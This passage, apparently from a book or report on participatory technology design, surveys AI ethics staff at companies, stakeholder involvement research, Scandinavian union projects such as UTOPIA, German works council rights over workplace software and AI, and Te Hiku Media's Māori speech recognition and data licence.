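Some companies employ people specifically to raise such concerns. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 25 people, mainly current or former members of teams responsible for AI ethics at technology companies. Four worked in machine learning without an ethics role. The researchers had contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements, legal advice or worries about privacy.

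Ethics staff mostly found their colleagues friendly, but they had little authority. Ali and colleagues identify three obstacles:

- *Launches.* Product managers controlled time and money, and resisted changes that would delay a release. Reviews went better at the start of a project, but teams often asked for one only after they had trained the model.
- *Metrics.* Companies rewarded staff for revenue or user numbers. An intern had to look for proof that leaving a product unchanged would cost more money than slowing its users down, and never saw evidence that strong.
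- *Reorganisations.* Ethics staff relied on personal relationships, which broke when companies rearranged their teams. The same intern had three bosses in three months.

They adapted much as the UX professionals had. One said she very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. This may get her into the meeting, but it gives her little to say when a less fair product would sell better.

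Staff who delayed a launch could damage their careers, because their employers judged them by the same metrics as everyone else. One man left a company where he had started the ethics programme after realising that, if a problem surfaced near a launch, he would have to act as the whistleblower without any protection. Interviewees thought the pressure was worse for people from marginalised groups, who often felt they had to speak up because they had experienced discrimination themselves. A Black woman described having to stay diplomatic in response to hostile comments.

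A few interviewees worked at companies with a formal process. Each product went through an impact assessment at the start, and a committee had to approve any sensitive use. The committee has a real decision right, which depends less on one person's courage, but the company's own staff hold it. Elsewhere, ethics teams may be little known. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of an AI ethics team at their company. Six replies from acquaintances are weak evidence, but product managers are the people such teams most need to reach.

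*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) gives a somewhat more hopeful account, in which AI ethics professionals sometimes gain enough power to introduce new practices and change products. It also warns against relying too much on these professionals without strong regulation.

### Why companies involve stakeholders

Employees could argue more strongly for affected people if their companies regularly heard from those people. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared what official guidance expects from stakeholder involvement with what companies do. They analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations outside the private sector, including the OECD, the White House and Amnesty International. They then surveyed 130 AI practitioners, mostly about one specific system each had worked on, and interviewed ten of them.

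The guidance described broader aims for involvement than the practitioners did. Of the 29 organisations, 26 recommended involvement to rebalance decision power, and 26 recommended it to understand the setting in which a system will operate. Twenty-two hoped it would help developers anticipate risks, 16 that it would increase public understanding and trust, and 15 that it would allow public scrutiny.

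| Question | Answer | Share of practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| Why involve stakeholders? | To understand their needs | 58% |
| | To understand their concerns | 52% |
| | To make the system easier to use | 48% |
| | To fit customers' expectations better | 41% |
| | To meet legal requirements | 28% |
| | To increase public trust | 14% |
| | To give agency to the people affected | 11% |
| Which outsiders took part? | Typical end users | 58% |
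| | Experts in the field | 23% |
| | Affected people who don't use the system | 11% |
| | The general public | 4% |
| How did outsiders take part? | Testing a prototype | 42% |
| | Usability testing | 41% |
| Who decided the scope of involvement? | Developers | 44% |
| | Top executives | 35% |
| | The company's lawyers | 35% |
| | The person responsible for ethics | 14% |
| | UX researchers | 9% |

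The last rows help explain why employees who do values work so often rely on persuasion. Those most likely to argue that the company should hear from more people seldom have the authority to make that decision.

Companies also left out people they knew they were affecting. About 42 of the 130 practitioners (32%) said their system affected people who did not use it, but only about 14 (11%) had involved such people. Even if all 14 were among the 42, two-thirds of the 42 had not involved them. About 36 said their system affected the general public, but only about 5 had involved the public, so at least six in seven of the 36 had not. Kallina and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that teams were more likely to involve a group when their system affected it. But so few teams involved non-users or the public that the test could easily have missed a real difference, and the counts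 are better evidence.

The interviews are more direct evidence than the survey that the motives were commercial. Nine of the ten interviewees described involvement as a way to meet clients' needs or find a market, and one said that his management cared only about whether customers would buy the product. The survey answers alone do not prove commercial motives. Kallina and colleagues count understanding people's needs and understanding their concerns among the traditional, customer-centred reasons, but a practitioner could choose both out of sympathy.

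None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's objective with its users or the people it affected. Management or a client usually set it, and only three interviewees mentioned asking outsiders whether it was worth pursuing. Eight said that what they learned from stakeholders could conflict with commercial interests, and seven said it could conflict with managers' or colleagues' beliefs. One had felt pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". When he reported serious risks to a vulnerable group, management indicated that it would do "a bit" once bad press began to affect the company's numbers, so Britney's tactic would have worked on those managers only after the harm was public.

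Most survey respondents came from Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, and the sample was mainly male and British. Kallina and colleagues had also advertised the study as about stakeholder involvement, so it probably attracted people interested in the subject, and practice elsewhere may be worse.

They recommend using the law to change companies' incentives. Practitioners who had selected legal requirements as a reason ranked them, on average, as their second most important reason. A compulsory impact assessment at the start of a project, while the objective is still being set, could make a company report how affected communities had helped to set it. But unless the communities or a regulator could reject the objective, a company could comply by describing two meetings and then build what it had planned.

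### Advocates whom nobody elected

Staff advocates can notice problems that are hidden from outside participants. The people working beneath a crane could not have found an error in the company's simulation, and a homeowner refused flood insurance would probably never learn that the software had rounded her coordinates. Employees see such problems while they are still easy to fix. A company that silenced these employees and relied only on public consultation would miss many of them.

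In *Blended, Not Bossy*, Shilton and Anderson (2017) compare several ways of assigning responsibility for ethics in a design team, including having stakeholders represent their own values and bringing in expert values advocates. An advocate can find problems but cannot accept a compromise on behalf of the people affected. Suppose a team building a GPS tracking system offers technicians an icon instead of control over tracking. A UX researcher advocating for the technicians can say that the icon is an improvement, but she can't agree to it for them.

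Francine's case shows how difficult it can be to speak for others. Some of her colleagues objected that refusing to help the client might harm disabled people who worked there. The migrant families and the disabled workers both had a stake in the decision, but neither group had chosen Francine or the colleagues who disagreed with her. She may have been right that the company should not help, but nobody asked either group. Management settled the matter on other grounds, fearing what would happen if any employee could stop work over personal values.

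Affected people also cannot replace an advocate who misunderstands them, and the employer can dismiss any advocate, even one who understands them well. If Laura changed jobs, students at tribal colleges could lose their advocate without knowing they had one. Francine feared that nobody at her own company would challenge management once the most outspoken employees had left.

A company could make its advocates more accountable without giving up its final say. In the GPS example, the researcher could show technicians the report, the engineers' task and the metric before the team adopted them. The technician from the clinic would probably notice at once that his request was missing. Confidentiality rules are an obstacle, since an employee who cannot talk to researchers about her work probably cannot show it to a client's technicians either. But the company wrote those rules and could make an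 exception.

Employees can also act together, which makes them harder to ignore or replace. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) documents 150 collective actions by technology workers and argues that employees can counter their companies' drive for growth and profit. If the app company's engineers jointly refused to build tracking outside working hours, management could not replace them with one contractor. The engineers would still be deciding on behalf of technicians at other firms, some of whom might want tracking left on when they work alone at night.

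## Trade unions and works councils with rights over workplace software

The technicians in the GPS example depended on employees of another company, whom they had not chosen and could not replace. Workers who belong to a trade union or elect a works council have their own representatives. In the 1970s, Scandinavian unions began to use this advantage to influence the computer systems employers were introducing. In Germany, an elected works council can stop an employer from using certain software until the two sides have settled the terms.

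### A research project that belonged to the union

In the late 1960s, Norwegian factories were bringing in programmable machines. Local branches of the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union asked their head office what this would mean for them, but head office was unsure too. *The Development of Computer Policies in Government, Political Parties, and Trade Unions* (Elgsaas and Hegna, 2009) reports that the union's 1970 congress resolved to oppose systems that treated people as "a mechanical and programmable production factor". Where management would not cooperate, the union would carry out its own studies.

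The union applied to a state research council for money to build knowledge at least equal to the employers'. The committee handling the application met on the premises of an employers' organisation, which tried to move the project to a technical institute it preferred. The union's leaders refused. The project leader was Kristen Nygaard, research director of the Norwegian Computing Center and one of the two designers of the programming language Simula. In an interview quoted by Bansler and Kraft in *Privilege and Invisibility in the New Work Order* (1994), he recalled that the council had been told many members of parliament would want to hear its reasons if it rejected the application. Nygaard and Terje Bergo, in *The Trade Unions* (1975), call the project the first major research project in Norway that a union ran without employers.

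Work began in January 1971 with a conventional plan for researchers to analyse the planning and control systems that manufacturers were adopting. Nygaard soon noticed that union representatives from the factories could not see what they would do with the analysis, and he feared that the reports would go unread. That autumn the steering committee redefined a result as an action by the union, nationally or in one workplace, that gave members more influence over data processing. A report was useful only if it led to such an action.

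The project group then wrote a textbook on planning, control and data processing, and from the summer of 1972 four local branches used it to investigate their own workplaces:

- At Hydraulikk in Brattvåg, the branch wrote an action programme on company policy.
- At the Kongsberg weapons factory, it evaluated a new control system.
- At the electrical company NEBB in Oslo, it examined the organisation, the control systems and working conditions.
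- At the Øglænd bicycle factory in Sandnes, it studied the plans for a new production building, among other things.

By the time the project ended in spring 1973, about 120 people had helped write its reports. Employers still decided which machines to buy, but the workers had chosen what to investigate, which few participants could do in the 80 AI projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed. The workers also learned to question a system before management had finished introducing it.

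### Technology agreements and a right in law

The first technology agreement followed soon afterwards at Viking-Askim, which wanted a new data system to control its production of car tyres. The local union asked Nygaard for help in its talks with management. The resulting contract gave employees the right to information about data systems and to take part in designing, introducing and using them. Bjerknes and Bratteteig date it to 1973, while Elgsaas and Hegna date it to 1974 and call it the first in the world. In 1975 the national union confederation and the employers' federation signed a framework agreement on the same subject, and the government reached a similar one with public-sector unions.

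These agreements assumed that a shop steward, the employees' elected workplace representative, would have the chance to learn enough to judge a system's effects. Workers had found that the experts employers hired could not explain their systems or understand the problems of the people who had to use them. A steward who understood the system could ask better questions and would answer to the workers rather than management.

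In 1977 Norway put much of this into law. Section 12 of the new Working Environment Act required employers to keep workers and their representatives informed about systems for planning and carrying out work, including planned changes, to train them to understand those systems, and to let them take part in the design. The section covered every enterprise in Norway, whether or not its systems used computers.

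Accounts of the law's origin differ. Elgsaas and Hegna call section 12 a direct result of the Iron and Metal project, though Elgsaas had sat on the project's steering committee and may have been inclined to credit it. Bjerknes and Bratteteig trace the law to an earlier programme of industrial democracy, which the union confederation and the employers' federation ran together in the 1960s. Both influences are plausible, since the earlier programme won acceptance for the principle and the project showed how it applied to computers. The union also had allies in government, as the Labour Party was in power and the politician who steered the bill through parliament had once led the iron and metal workers at a large shipyard.

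If managers at a tyre factory had planned software to schedule each worker's tasks, section 12 would have let the workers learn about it early and help design it. But the section did not specify what would happen if the workers wanted a different system or none at all. In the terms used earlier, it guaranteed participation and made influence more likely, without giving workers a right to block a decision.

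The provision remains in Lovdata's *Act relating to the working environment, working hours and employment protection, etc* (2005), where section 4-2 has almost the same wording, including the duty to let employees take part in designing the systems. Still, union representation based on agreements is considered more influential in Norway than workers' legal rights, according to OSHwiki, a reference site on safety and health at work. One likely reason is that people need time, training and backing to make much use of a right to take part.

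### Sweden and Denmark follow

Researchers in the neighbouring countries started similar projects. Those on DEMOS, which began in Sweden in 1975, assumed that workers and employers had a conflict of interest that better communication could not remove. They therefore proposed a negotiation model in which a union would investigate a planned system separately and then bargain over it. *The Collective Resource Approach* (Kraft and Bansler, 1992) explains why the separate investigation mattered. Workers who join a project group that management has appointed may end up as "hostages", bound to a result they could not influence. With their own study group, they could bring a counter-proposal backed by other union members.

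The Danish project DUE, from 1977 to 1980, focused on building the unions' knowledge. Bødker (1996), in *Creating Conditions for Participation*, reports that it led to a one-week course that took up to 500 union members a year for about 13 years. Members spent much of the week in groups, planning what their local union could do next. At full capacity the course would have reached about 6,500 people, far more than attended any of the design workshops described earlier.

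The Danish researchers also needed political help to get funding. Morten Kyng, one of them, said in an interview that a government technology council did not want to fund a project run with unions, but did so after union confederation officials unofficially warned that the council's membership would otherwise change. He also attributed the grant to Denmark having a Social Democratic government at the time.

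### Why the printers wanted their own technology

By 1980, researchers and unions had found that a union could bargain over how to use a system, but that the products on sale often left little to bargain over. If every page-layout system on the market was designed for one person to do the work of three, negotiation could not save the other two jobs. The research programme for the next project, which Lundin (2011) quotes in *Designing Democracy*, called existing technology an "insurmountable barrier" to the unions' demands for good work.

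Computers were taking over typesetting, and many graphic workers, the typographers and other skilled workers who prepared pages for printing, were losing their jobs. In the United States and Britain the whole occupation seemed in danger, and unions there mostly resisted the new machines. The Nordic Graphic Workers' Union instead chose to help develop a different machine. Its project, UTOPIA, ran from 1981 to the mid-1980s with researchers from Sweden and Denmark. Two Swedish public bodies, the Center for Working Life and the National Board for Technical Development, provided most of the money.

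UTOPIA dealt with two parts of newspaper production, page make-up (arranging text and pictures on a page) and image processing. The researchers first drew formal diagrams of the work, as system designers usually did, but the graphic workers found them too abstract to discuss. So the team built a laboratory where they could act out a working day using mock-ups of equipment that did not yet exist. *Co-operative Design*, by Bødker, Ehn and colleagues, describes wooden computer mice, a cardboard laser printer and menus drawn on paper. Slides showed what would appear on the screen after each command, and the group used waxed cards to try out different ways of dividing the work.

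A typographer could lay out a page on the mock-up. If she reached for a tool that was missing, or could not see the whole page when she needed to, the designers learned something she might never have mentioned in an interview. The researchers called this design-by-doing. It suited skilled workers because much of their knowledge was manual and visual, and because they did not have to learn the designers' vocabulary first.

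Only five union members worked on the project directly, four in Stockholm and one in Aarhus, but they had the union to report to. It appointed a group with representatives from four countries to follow the work, and all of the union's roughly 50,000 members received the final issue of the project's newsletter.

### What happened to the specification

The team gave its requirements for a new system to Liber, a Swedish state-owned publisher that was developing a text-and-image system called TIPS in a project worth about $10 million. Some newspapers tested a pilot version, but Liber ran short of capital before it had finished a commercial product. Bødker and colleagues, who took part in UTOPIA, report that the image system ran in real production at the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet. Bjerknes and Bratteteig write that the application was "never used", which is too sweeping if it includes the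 pilot.

What happened at Aftonbladet was worse for the union than Liber's lack of money. UTOPIA's members had arranged with Liber to help install the system and to recommend how the newspaper should organise work and training around it. According to Kraft and Bansler, management refused to cooperate and the journalists' union also opposed the experiment. The newspaper kept the technology but dropped the new organisation of work. The workers had therefore influenced the tool but not the jobs of the people using it, although the tool was meant to improve those jobs. This happened at a Social Democratic newspaper, whose owner could be expected to sympathise with a union more than most.

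UTOPIA was more useful in other ways. In 1983 it published specifications of what workers should demand from new technology, and unions used them in collective bargaining. Many designers later adopted its mock-ups, which worked just as well without a union. Lundin cites an observer who noted in 1990 that graphic workers in Sweden had kept their occupation to a much greater extent than those in English-speaking countries. Swedish unions were strong in every industry, however, so graphic workers might have kept their jobs without UTOPIA.

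In a later Swedish scheme, unions influenced manufacturers without having to design a product. TCO, a confederation of white-collar unions with 1.3 million members, set environmental standards for computer equipment and certified models that met them. Buyers wanted the label, which gave manufacturers a commercial reason to comply. By 2000, more than 100 million people were using equipment or screens that carried it, most without knowing that it came from a union. But the way an office divides its work is much harder to certify than the quality of a screen.

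### The typists in the composing room

Newspapers also employed typists, mostly women, who keyed in articles that journalists had written on typewriters. If journalists began to write on computers, nobody would need to retype their articles. Gunnarson and Lodin argued in 1983 that the typists could benefit from the new technology by taking over some of the typographers' tasks. Bjerknes and Bratteteig found little sign of this idea in the work agreements that UTOPIA approved. They conclude that the project supported skilled graphic workers at the expense of women and unskilled men, continuing a long history of craft guilds and unions guarding their trades.

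A printers' union exists to look after printers, and its members were in real danger, which explains UTOPIA's narrow membership but does not make it democratic. The typists were affected at least as much as the typographers, and the union's control of the agenda made it easy to treat the typists' tasks as a side issue. The journalists' opposition at Aftonbladet suggests that the narrow membership was also a practical mistake, because a system for a whole newsroom needed the support of people whose roles the laboratory had mostly simulated. Where two groups of workers compete for the same tasks, giving one group the right to decide can leave the other worse off.

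### Whether the projects changed anything

Kraft and Bansler started a dispute in 1992 by arguing that these projects had little effect on everyday practice in Scandinavian workplaces. They drew on research by Danish colleagues and on their own long study of how Danish companies introduced technology. One Danish review found that local unions lacked time and knowledge, joined after management had made the important decisions, and often could not find a clear point at which to make a demand. Four case studies found unions mostly on the defensive, trying to slow changes down and worrying almost entirely about job numbers.

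Kraft and Bansler blamed the industrial relations system as well as the unions. Danish employers had to tell a joint committee about planned technology and listen to the response, and either side could call in a mediator. But workers could not veto the plan, and they could not strike over it while a collective agreement was in force. National unions had spent decades building this cooperative system and had little wish to upset it. Pelle Ehn, who led UTOPIA, said in an interview that by the end of DEMOS the Swedish union confederation had changed its policy and begun to criticise the researchers.

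Kyng replied in *Collective Resources Meets Puritanism* (1994). By Bansler and Kraft's account, he objected that they had misrepresented the researchers and offered opinions without evidence. He also pointed out that the approach had developed since the 1970s and its supporters had long recognised its limits. He quoted a 1987 book chapter in which he and Ehn admitted that a local union could not really compete with management's resources. Bansler and Kraft answered that the same passage began by calling the strategy "workable and most useful". They conceded one error. They had written that unions paid for the early projects, but governments had paid for them.

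Kraft and Bansler's paper cites several Danish studies that reached similar conclusions, so the charge that they had no evidence is unfair. But their evidence is strongest for Denmark, and they generalised from it to countries with different laws. Norway's section 12 came partly from this movement and still applies to every employer. The 13 years of Danish courses suggest that unions did not ignore the movement, although a course can be popular without changing what happens at work. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the projects seldom changed the systems workers used every day, but not the stronger claim, which Bjerknes and Bratteteig attribute to Kraft and Bansler, that the research had little or no effect on society.

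Evidence on the other side also has weaknesses. Elgsaas and Hegna write that Norwegian employers introduced data systems in the 1970s and 1980s mostly without conflict, largely because of the unions' involvement and section 12. The lack of conflict could mean that workers got what they wanted or, as Kraft and Bansler would read it, that they saw no point in objecting. Finding out which would require comparing employers' original plans with the systems they installed. The UTOPIA researchers had good reason to stress success but were more candid. Looking back in 2000, Bødker and colleagues wrote that the period had brought important changes in laws and agreements, but that work itself "did not really become more 'rewarding'".

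### From union politics to the designer's conscience

In 1995, Bjerknes and Bratteteig made a different complaint, that researchers had shifted from politics to ethics. In the 1970s, researchers had tried to change the rules under which companies developed systems, by strengthening unions and winning laws and agreements. From the mid-1980s they turned to individual projects, and democracy came to depend on how well the system developer treated users.

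They included their own work in the criticism. In the Florence project, from 1984 to 1987, they built software for nurses' daily work in two hospital wards. One ward kept using the pilot system after the project ended, whereas UTOPIA's typographers did not keep using theirs. But the nurses' influence was limited to the ward. Their system would have been more useful if it had connected with others in the hospital, but people outside the ward made that decision.

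Both sides of the earlier dispute provide evidence for the shift. Kyng and Joan Greenbaum wrote in a 1991 book on cooperative design that issues of democracy "have been swept to the side here". The UTOPIA veterans later said they had become "more of designers than of politicians". The change taught them a great deal about making participation work in practice, but it also made the methods easy to use where workers had no power. Bansler and Kraft predicted that American managers, few of whom faced a union, would pick the techniques that raised output and leave the rest.

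A Danish project from the early 1990s shows what participants lost. Researchers worked with 40 to 50 people, including managers, at a local branch of the government's labour inspectorate. They ran seminars, built prototypes and proposed replacing the branch's terminals with networked workstations. Bødker, one of the researchers, reports that headquarters then decided to buy PCs, which nearly ended the project, and that a new branch manager did not share the trust the researchers had built up. By the end, inspectors did the typing that secretaries had done, and managers increasingly measured work in numbers. Some staff had gained useful skills and a say in how their own groups used the software, but none of them could have stopped the larger changes.

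A developer who takes users' side in such a project has little protection. Bjerknes and Bratteteig noted that doctors and nurses have professional organisations to support them in a conflict, while system developers carried the responsibility alone. Ethics staff at technology companies are often in the same position today. Bjerknes and Bratteteig wanted researchers to again combine local action with national strategy, as the Iron and Metal project had. In that project, workers in four factories found out what they needed, and their union turned the findings into demands that bound employers who had never met a researcher. But they doubted that unions alone could do this again. By 1995 unemployment had weakened the unions, which also had trouble representing temporary workers and people without jobs.

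Other countries had different institutions. At a conference in Vienna, a researcher described a Californian company whose employees had used an internal bulletin board to criticise management until managers shut it down. Bansler and Kraft recall that the Europeans in the audience asked where the works council had been, and the Americans asked, "what works council?"

### What a German works council can stop

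In Germany, employees can elect a works council in any private workplace with at least five permanent staff. The council is legally separate from the unions, although many of its members belong to one. On certain subjects it has a right of co-determination, which means the employer may not act without its agreement. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act applies this right to the introduction and use of technical devices "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance" of employees.

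Parliament passed the provision in 1972, with time clocks and cameras in mind rather than office software. Germany's Federal Labour Court has since interpreted it very broadly, holding that a device is "designed" to monitor if it is technically able to, whatever the employer intends. Nearly all workplace software records who did what and when. In a 2018 dispute about an ordinary Excel attendance spreadsheet, the court confirmed that trivial cases are not exempt.

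If a German repair firm with 60 employees and a five-member works council wanted to buy the app that tracks technicians by GPS, the process would go roughly as follows.

1. The employer tells the council about the plan early enough for its views to affect the decision, and hands over the relevant documents.
2. The council finds out what the app records, who can see it and how long the data stays on file. It may need an outside expert, whom the employer pays.
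3. The two sides negotiate a works agreement, which binds the employer and covers the technicians directly. It might limit tracking to paid hours, let technicians switch it off at lunch, and forbid managers to use locations as evidence in disciplinary cases.
4. If they cannot agree, either side can go to a conciliation committee, with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. If the first vote is tied, the chair votes in a second round. The committee's decision replaces the missing agreement.
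5. If the employer switches the app on without an agreement or a decision, the council can ask a labour court to order it to stop.

In the earlier example, a technician's wish to decide when his manager could see him never reached the engineers. A works council could write that wish into a binding document. Because he and his colleagues had elected the council and could vote it out, it could also accept a compromise on his behalf, which even a sympathetic UX researcher could not do.

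The right falls short of a veto because a chair whom neither side controls can settle the dispute. An employer with a reasonable plan will usually get its software, with conditions. But under the German rule it cannot simply wait for talks with the council to end and then proceed, as it could under the Scandinavian rules.

| Rule | What employees are entitled to | What happens if they object |
|---|---|---|
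| Section 12 in Norway (1977) | Information, training and a part in designing the system | The section itself gives them no power to stop it |
| Danish cooperation agreement, as Kraft and Bansler described it in 1992 | Notice of planned technology and a hearing | Either side can call in a mediator, but workers have no veto |
| Section 87(1) no. 6 in Germany | Agreement before the employer uses software that can monitor them | A conciliation committee makes a binding decision |

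German works councils have more power to refuse software than Norwegian workers had under section 12, but less of a role in designing it. They usually get involved after the employer has chosen a product, and they negotiate over its settings. UTOPIA's typographers could shape a product from the start, but they could not make any newspaper organise work around it.

### Artificial intelligence and the works council

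A council of five repair workers and clerks cannot easily judge a machine-learning system. Normally a council that wants an expert has to show that it needs one, and an employer can gain time by disputing this. Since a 2021 amendment, the law treats an expert as necessary if a council has to assess the introduction or use of AI to do its job. The two sides must still agree on the person and the fee. The Act does not define AI, so an employer might argue that its scheduling software only uses statistics and isn't AI.

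The same amendment made clear that employers must inform the council when they plan to use AI in working procedures. It also confirmed that a council keeps its rights over guidelines for selecting staff, for example in hiring or transfers, even when an AI system draws up the guidelines. These changes addressed the problem that the Iron and Metal Workers had identified in 1970, that only one side in a negotiation understands the system. An expert brought in for one negotiation helps less than a textbook and a trained steward, because the knowledge may leave with the expert.

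Chatbots have exposed a gap in works councils' legal rights. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from allowing staff to use ChatGPT. The company had published guidelines for using the chatbot, which employees reached through a web browser with private accounts. The court reasoned that the employer was not monitoring employees because it could not see what they typed or when. An existing agreement covered the browser. The court also considered the guidelines to be about how employees carried out their work, which an employer may direct alone.

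If the company had bought business accounts and could read the logs, the council would probably have had a right to negotiate. The ruling follows the wording of the law, but it lets an employer avoid co-determination by allowing staff to use private accounts. This may be worse for the company's confidential data, and it leaves employees to deal with the chatbot's provider by themselves.

The case also shows how much a council's power depends on whether software can "monitor" employees. An employee may care more about whether a chatbot will take over her job, make her work duller or give customers wrong answers in her name, but section 87(1) no. 6 does not cover those questions unless the software can also record what she does. Other parts of the Act require larger employers to negotiate over major changes to a business, and a council can force them to compensate people who lose their jobs,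 but it cannot use those rules to prevent the change. A council worried about redundancies may therefore bargain hard over log files, because it can withhold its consent to them.

### Delay, and the people without a council

German employers' associations have long complained that the provision is too broad. Because almost any program can record what its users do, an employer may have to negotiate over harmless tools and over updates that add a new function. Negotiations have no fixed deadline, and a conciliation committee can add months. The complaint is justified when a company's competitors abroad install the same software in a week.

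Some delay is unavoidable because a right to refuse means little once the software is in use. The technicians at the repair firm could hardly negotiate about tracking after being tracked for a year. The complaint about trivial cases is stronger, but the two sides can resolve much of it themselves. A framework agreement can set standard terms for ordinary office programs and reserve full negotiations for software that scores, ranks or locates people. A narrower law that covered only software intended for monitoring would save more time, but it would let employers decide what they intended.

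Companies also buy software for all their sites at once. In 2022 the Federal Labour Court held that the company-wide works council, rather than the council at a single site, was responsible for negotiating over Microsoft 365 when the company ran it centrally. This spares the employer from negotiating separately at each site, but employees at one site may be bound by terms that their own representatives would have refused.

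No works council can negotiate over how a vendor trains its model. In *Participatory AI*, Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, including Bødker, apply the Scandinavian tradition to AI (2025). They accept that training a foundation model costs too much for community-based processes to realistically take part, and they focus on systems that organisations build on top of such models. A council works at that level too. It can insist that managers never see an employee's conversations with a chatbot, but if the vendor changes the underlying model, the council can only press the employer to switch the chatbot off.

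A works council exists only where staff have elected one, and fewer than half of Germany's private-sector employees have one. Small firms usually have none. Works councils don't represent senior executives or self-employed contractors, though an app may track contractors more closely than any employee. A self-employed courier can log out of the app but has no representative who can make the company negotiate.

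Customers and the public have no part in the process either. Suppose the housing association with the rent-arrears software were German. Its works council could refuse to let the program record how many calls each debt adviser makes in an hour, and a court would enforce the refusal. The council would have no comparable right over the score the program gives each tenant. Its members might object to early evictions, or might accept them in return for better terms on their own call records, but the 1,000 households would have no say in either case.

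## Communities that control the system: Māori speech technology and Wikipedia

A German works council can set conditions on an employer's software but doesn't own it. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, built its own speech-recognition system and decides who may use the recordings it was trained on. This is close to the "own" mode in Delgado and colleagues' typology. Wikipedia's volunteer editors don't own the website or its servers, but in June 2025 their objections stopped a trial of AI-written article summaries before it began.

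### Speech recognition for te reo Māori

Te Hiku is a charity founded in 1990. It belongs collectively to five iwi, or tribes, according to a media release from RNZ, New Zealand's public radio broadcaster. Over more than 30 years it built a large archive of recordings in te reo Māori, the Māori language, and wanted transcripts of them. Te Hiku and a local company, Dragonfly Data Science, set out to automate the transcription in a project called Kōrero Māori ("Speak Māori"), according to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*.

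A speech recogniser learns from recordings matched with the correct text. An archive without transcripts lacks that text, so Te Hiku asked people to read out phrases it already had in writing. In NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku says the team began with elders because it wanted to transcribe speech like theirs, but then also needed learners, children and middle-aged people. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases, which gave Te Hiku more than 300 hours of speech.

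*Māori text to speech model spurns big tech's values* (2026) reports that the system is 92% accurate for te reo and 82% for bilingual speech. If accuracy is measured by word, a 1,000-word interview would contain about 80 errors in te reo, or 180 if the speaker kept switching to English. Someone would still have to correct the transcript, but would not have to type it from scratch. Te Hiku built the system into Kaituhi, an online transcription tool, and also made Rongo, an app for practising pronunciation.

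Te Hiku itself chose to work on speech recognition because it had an archive to transcribe. It could have decided to hire more typists instead of using AI. Stakeholders could not rule out AI in any of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed.

### What the licence allows and who decides

Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that Indigenous peoples should control data from or about them. Te Hiku Media applies it through its Kaitiakitanga License. *Kaitiakitanga* means guardianship, and a *kaitiaki* looks after something for other people. The license's terms refer throughout to *tikanga*, Māori customs and values. Te Hiku wrote one version of the license for recordings people make in Rongo and others for its remaining tools.

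| Data or tool | Guardian | What the licence allows | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings from Rongo | Te Hiku | Improving Te Hiku's services and models | Uses that conflict with tikanga or do nothing for te reo |
| The Papa Reo API, through which other programs use the speech tools | Te Hiku | Use on Te Hiku's terms | Unrestricted open access |
| Files that people upload to Kaituhi | Whoever uploaded them | Sharing them within an organisation, or letting Te Hiku improve its tools with them, if the guardian thinks tikanga permits it | Te Hiku taking over as guardian |

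The last row means that Te Hiku follows the rule it applies to others. If another iwi's radio station transcribes an interview with Kaituhi, Te Hiku Media's own terms leave that station in charge of the recording. Te Hiku has also worked under other people's conditions. The RNZ release on archive recordings forbids any rebroadcast or reuse beyond what the parties agreed, and requires a review of how well the tools handle dialects and names no longer in use.

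Te Hiku Media uses open-source software but refuses to open its own tools to everyone. It argues that people need resources to benefit from public goods, and that colonisation has held back Māori people's ability to develop and innovate. In its view, simply opening the tools and data would let outsiders colonise Māori again, this time digitally. Birhane and colleagues had a similar worry about the African translation project Masakhane. The refusal may also delay Māori projects, because a Māori student who wants to build a language game must ask permission too.

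Te Hiku applies the licence by judgement more than by fixed rules. Suppose a bank wants the speech recogniser for its telephone line. Te Hiku could agree if this would let customers speak te reo, and refuse if the bank also planned to identify Māori callers and offer them worse loans. A standard software licence would probably treat both requests alike. *Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika*, a journal article about the organisation, treats Māori self-determination "as a way of life informed by tikanga Māori" rather than as a set of legal clauses.

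This flexibility gives a lot of power to whoever interprets tikanga. In 2024, two of Te Hiku's three executives were Māori with family ties to the region, and the third was Hawaiian. Nine of the 11 people on its data science project were Indigenous. Te Hiku also calls the licence a work in progress and can change it. Contributors therefore depend on Te Hiku's continuing good judgement, though they have more reason to trust an organisation their own tribes own than an overseas company.

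### Who paid, and what outsiders can still take

New Zealand's Ka Hao Fund paid for Kōrero Māori. Mahelona (2022), in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, credits a claim over 4G radio spectrum with funding the speech-recognition research. Māori bring such claims under the Treaty of Waitangi, which Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840. In 1986 the tribunal that hears them agreed that the language was a *taonga*, or treasure, and in 1990 the New Zealand Māori Council claimed an interest in radio frequencies. The tribunal's recommendations are generally not binding, and the Crown followed them to varying degrees. Still, Te Hiku could build its own system partly because other Māori had spent decades establishing rights to the language and the airwaves.

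Te Hiku's largest project, Papa Reo, aims to help smaller Indigenous communities build their own language tools. Scoop reported that the government awarded the project NZ$13 million in 2019 and that its partners included Cambridge University's speech group and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Papa Reo was the only project of its kind not led by a university. ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, reports that Te Hiku's licence covers all its outside partnerships.

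Te Hiku's seven-year research grant started in 2020 and runs out in late 2026 or in 2027. According to Te Māngai Pāho's *Statement of Performance Expectations* (2026), the government's 2026 budget gave Māori media NZ$48 million over four years, and the government expects broadcasters to become more digital and produce more content in te reo. That money is for the whole sector, so Te Hiku cannot count on it to replace the grant, and it will still have to pay the engineers who maintain its models.

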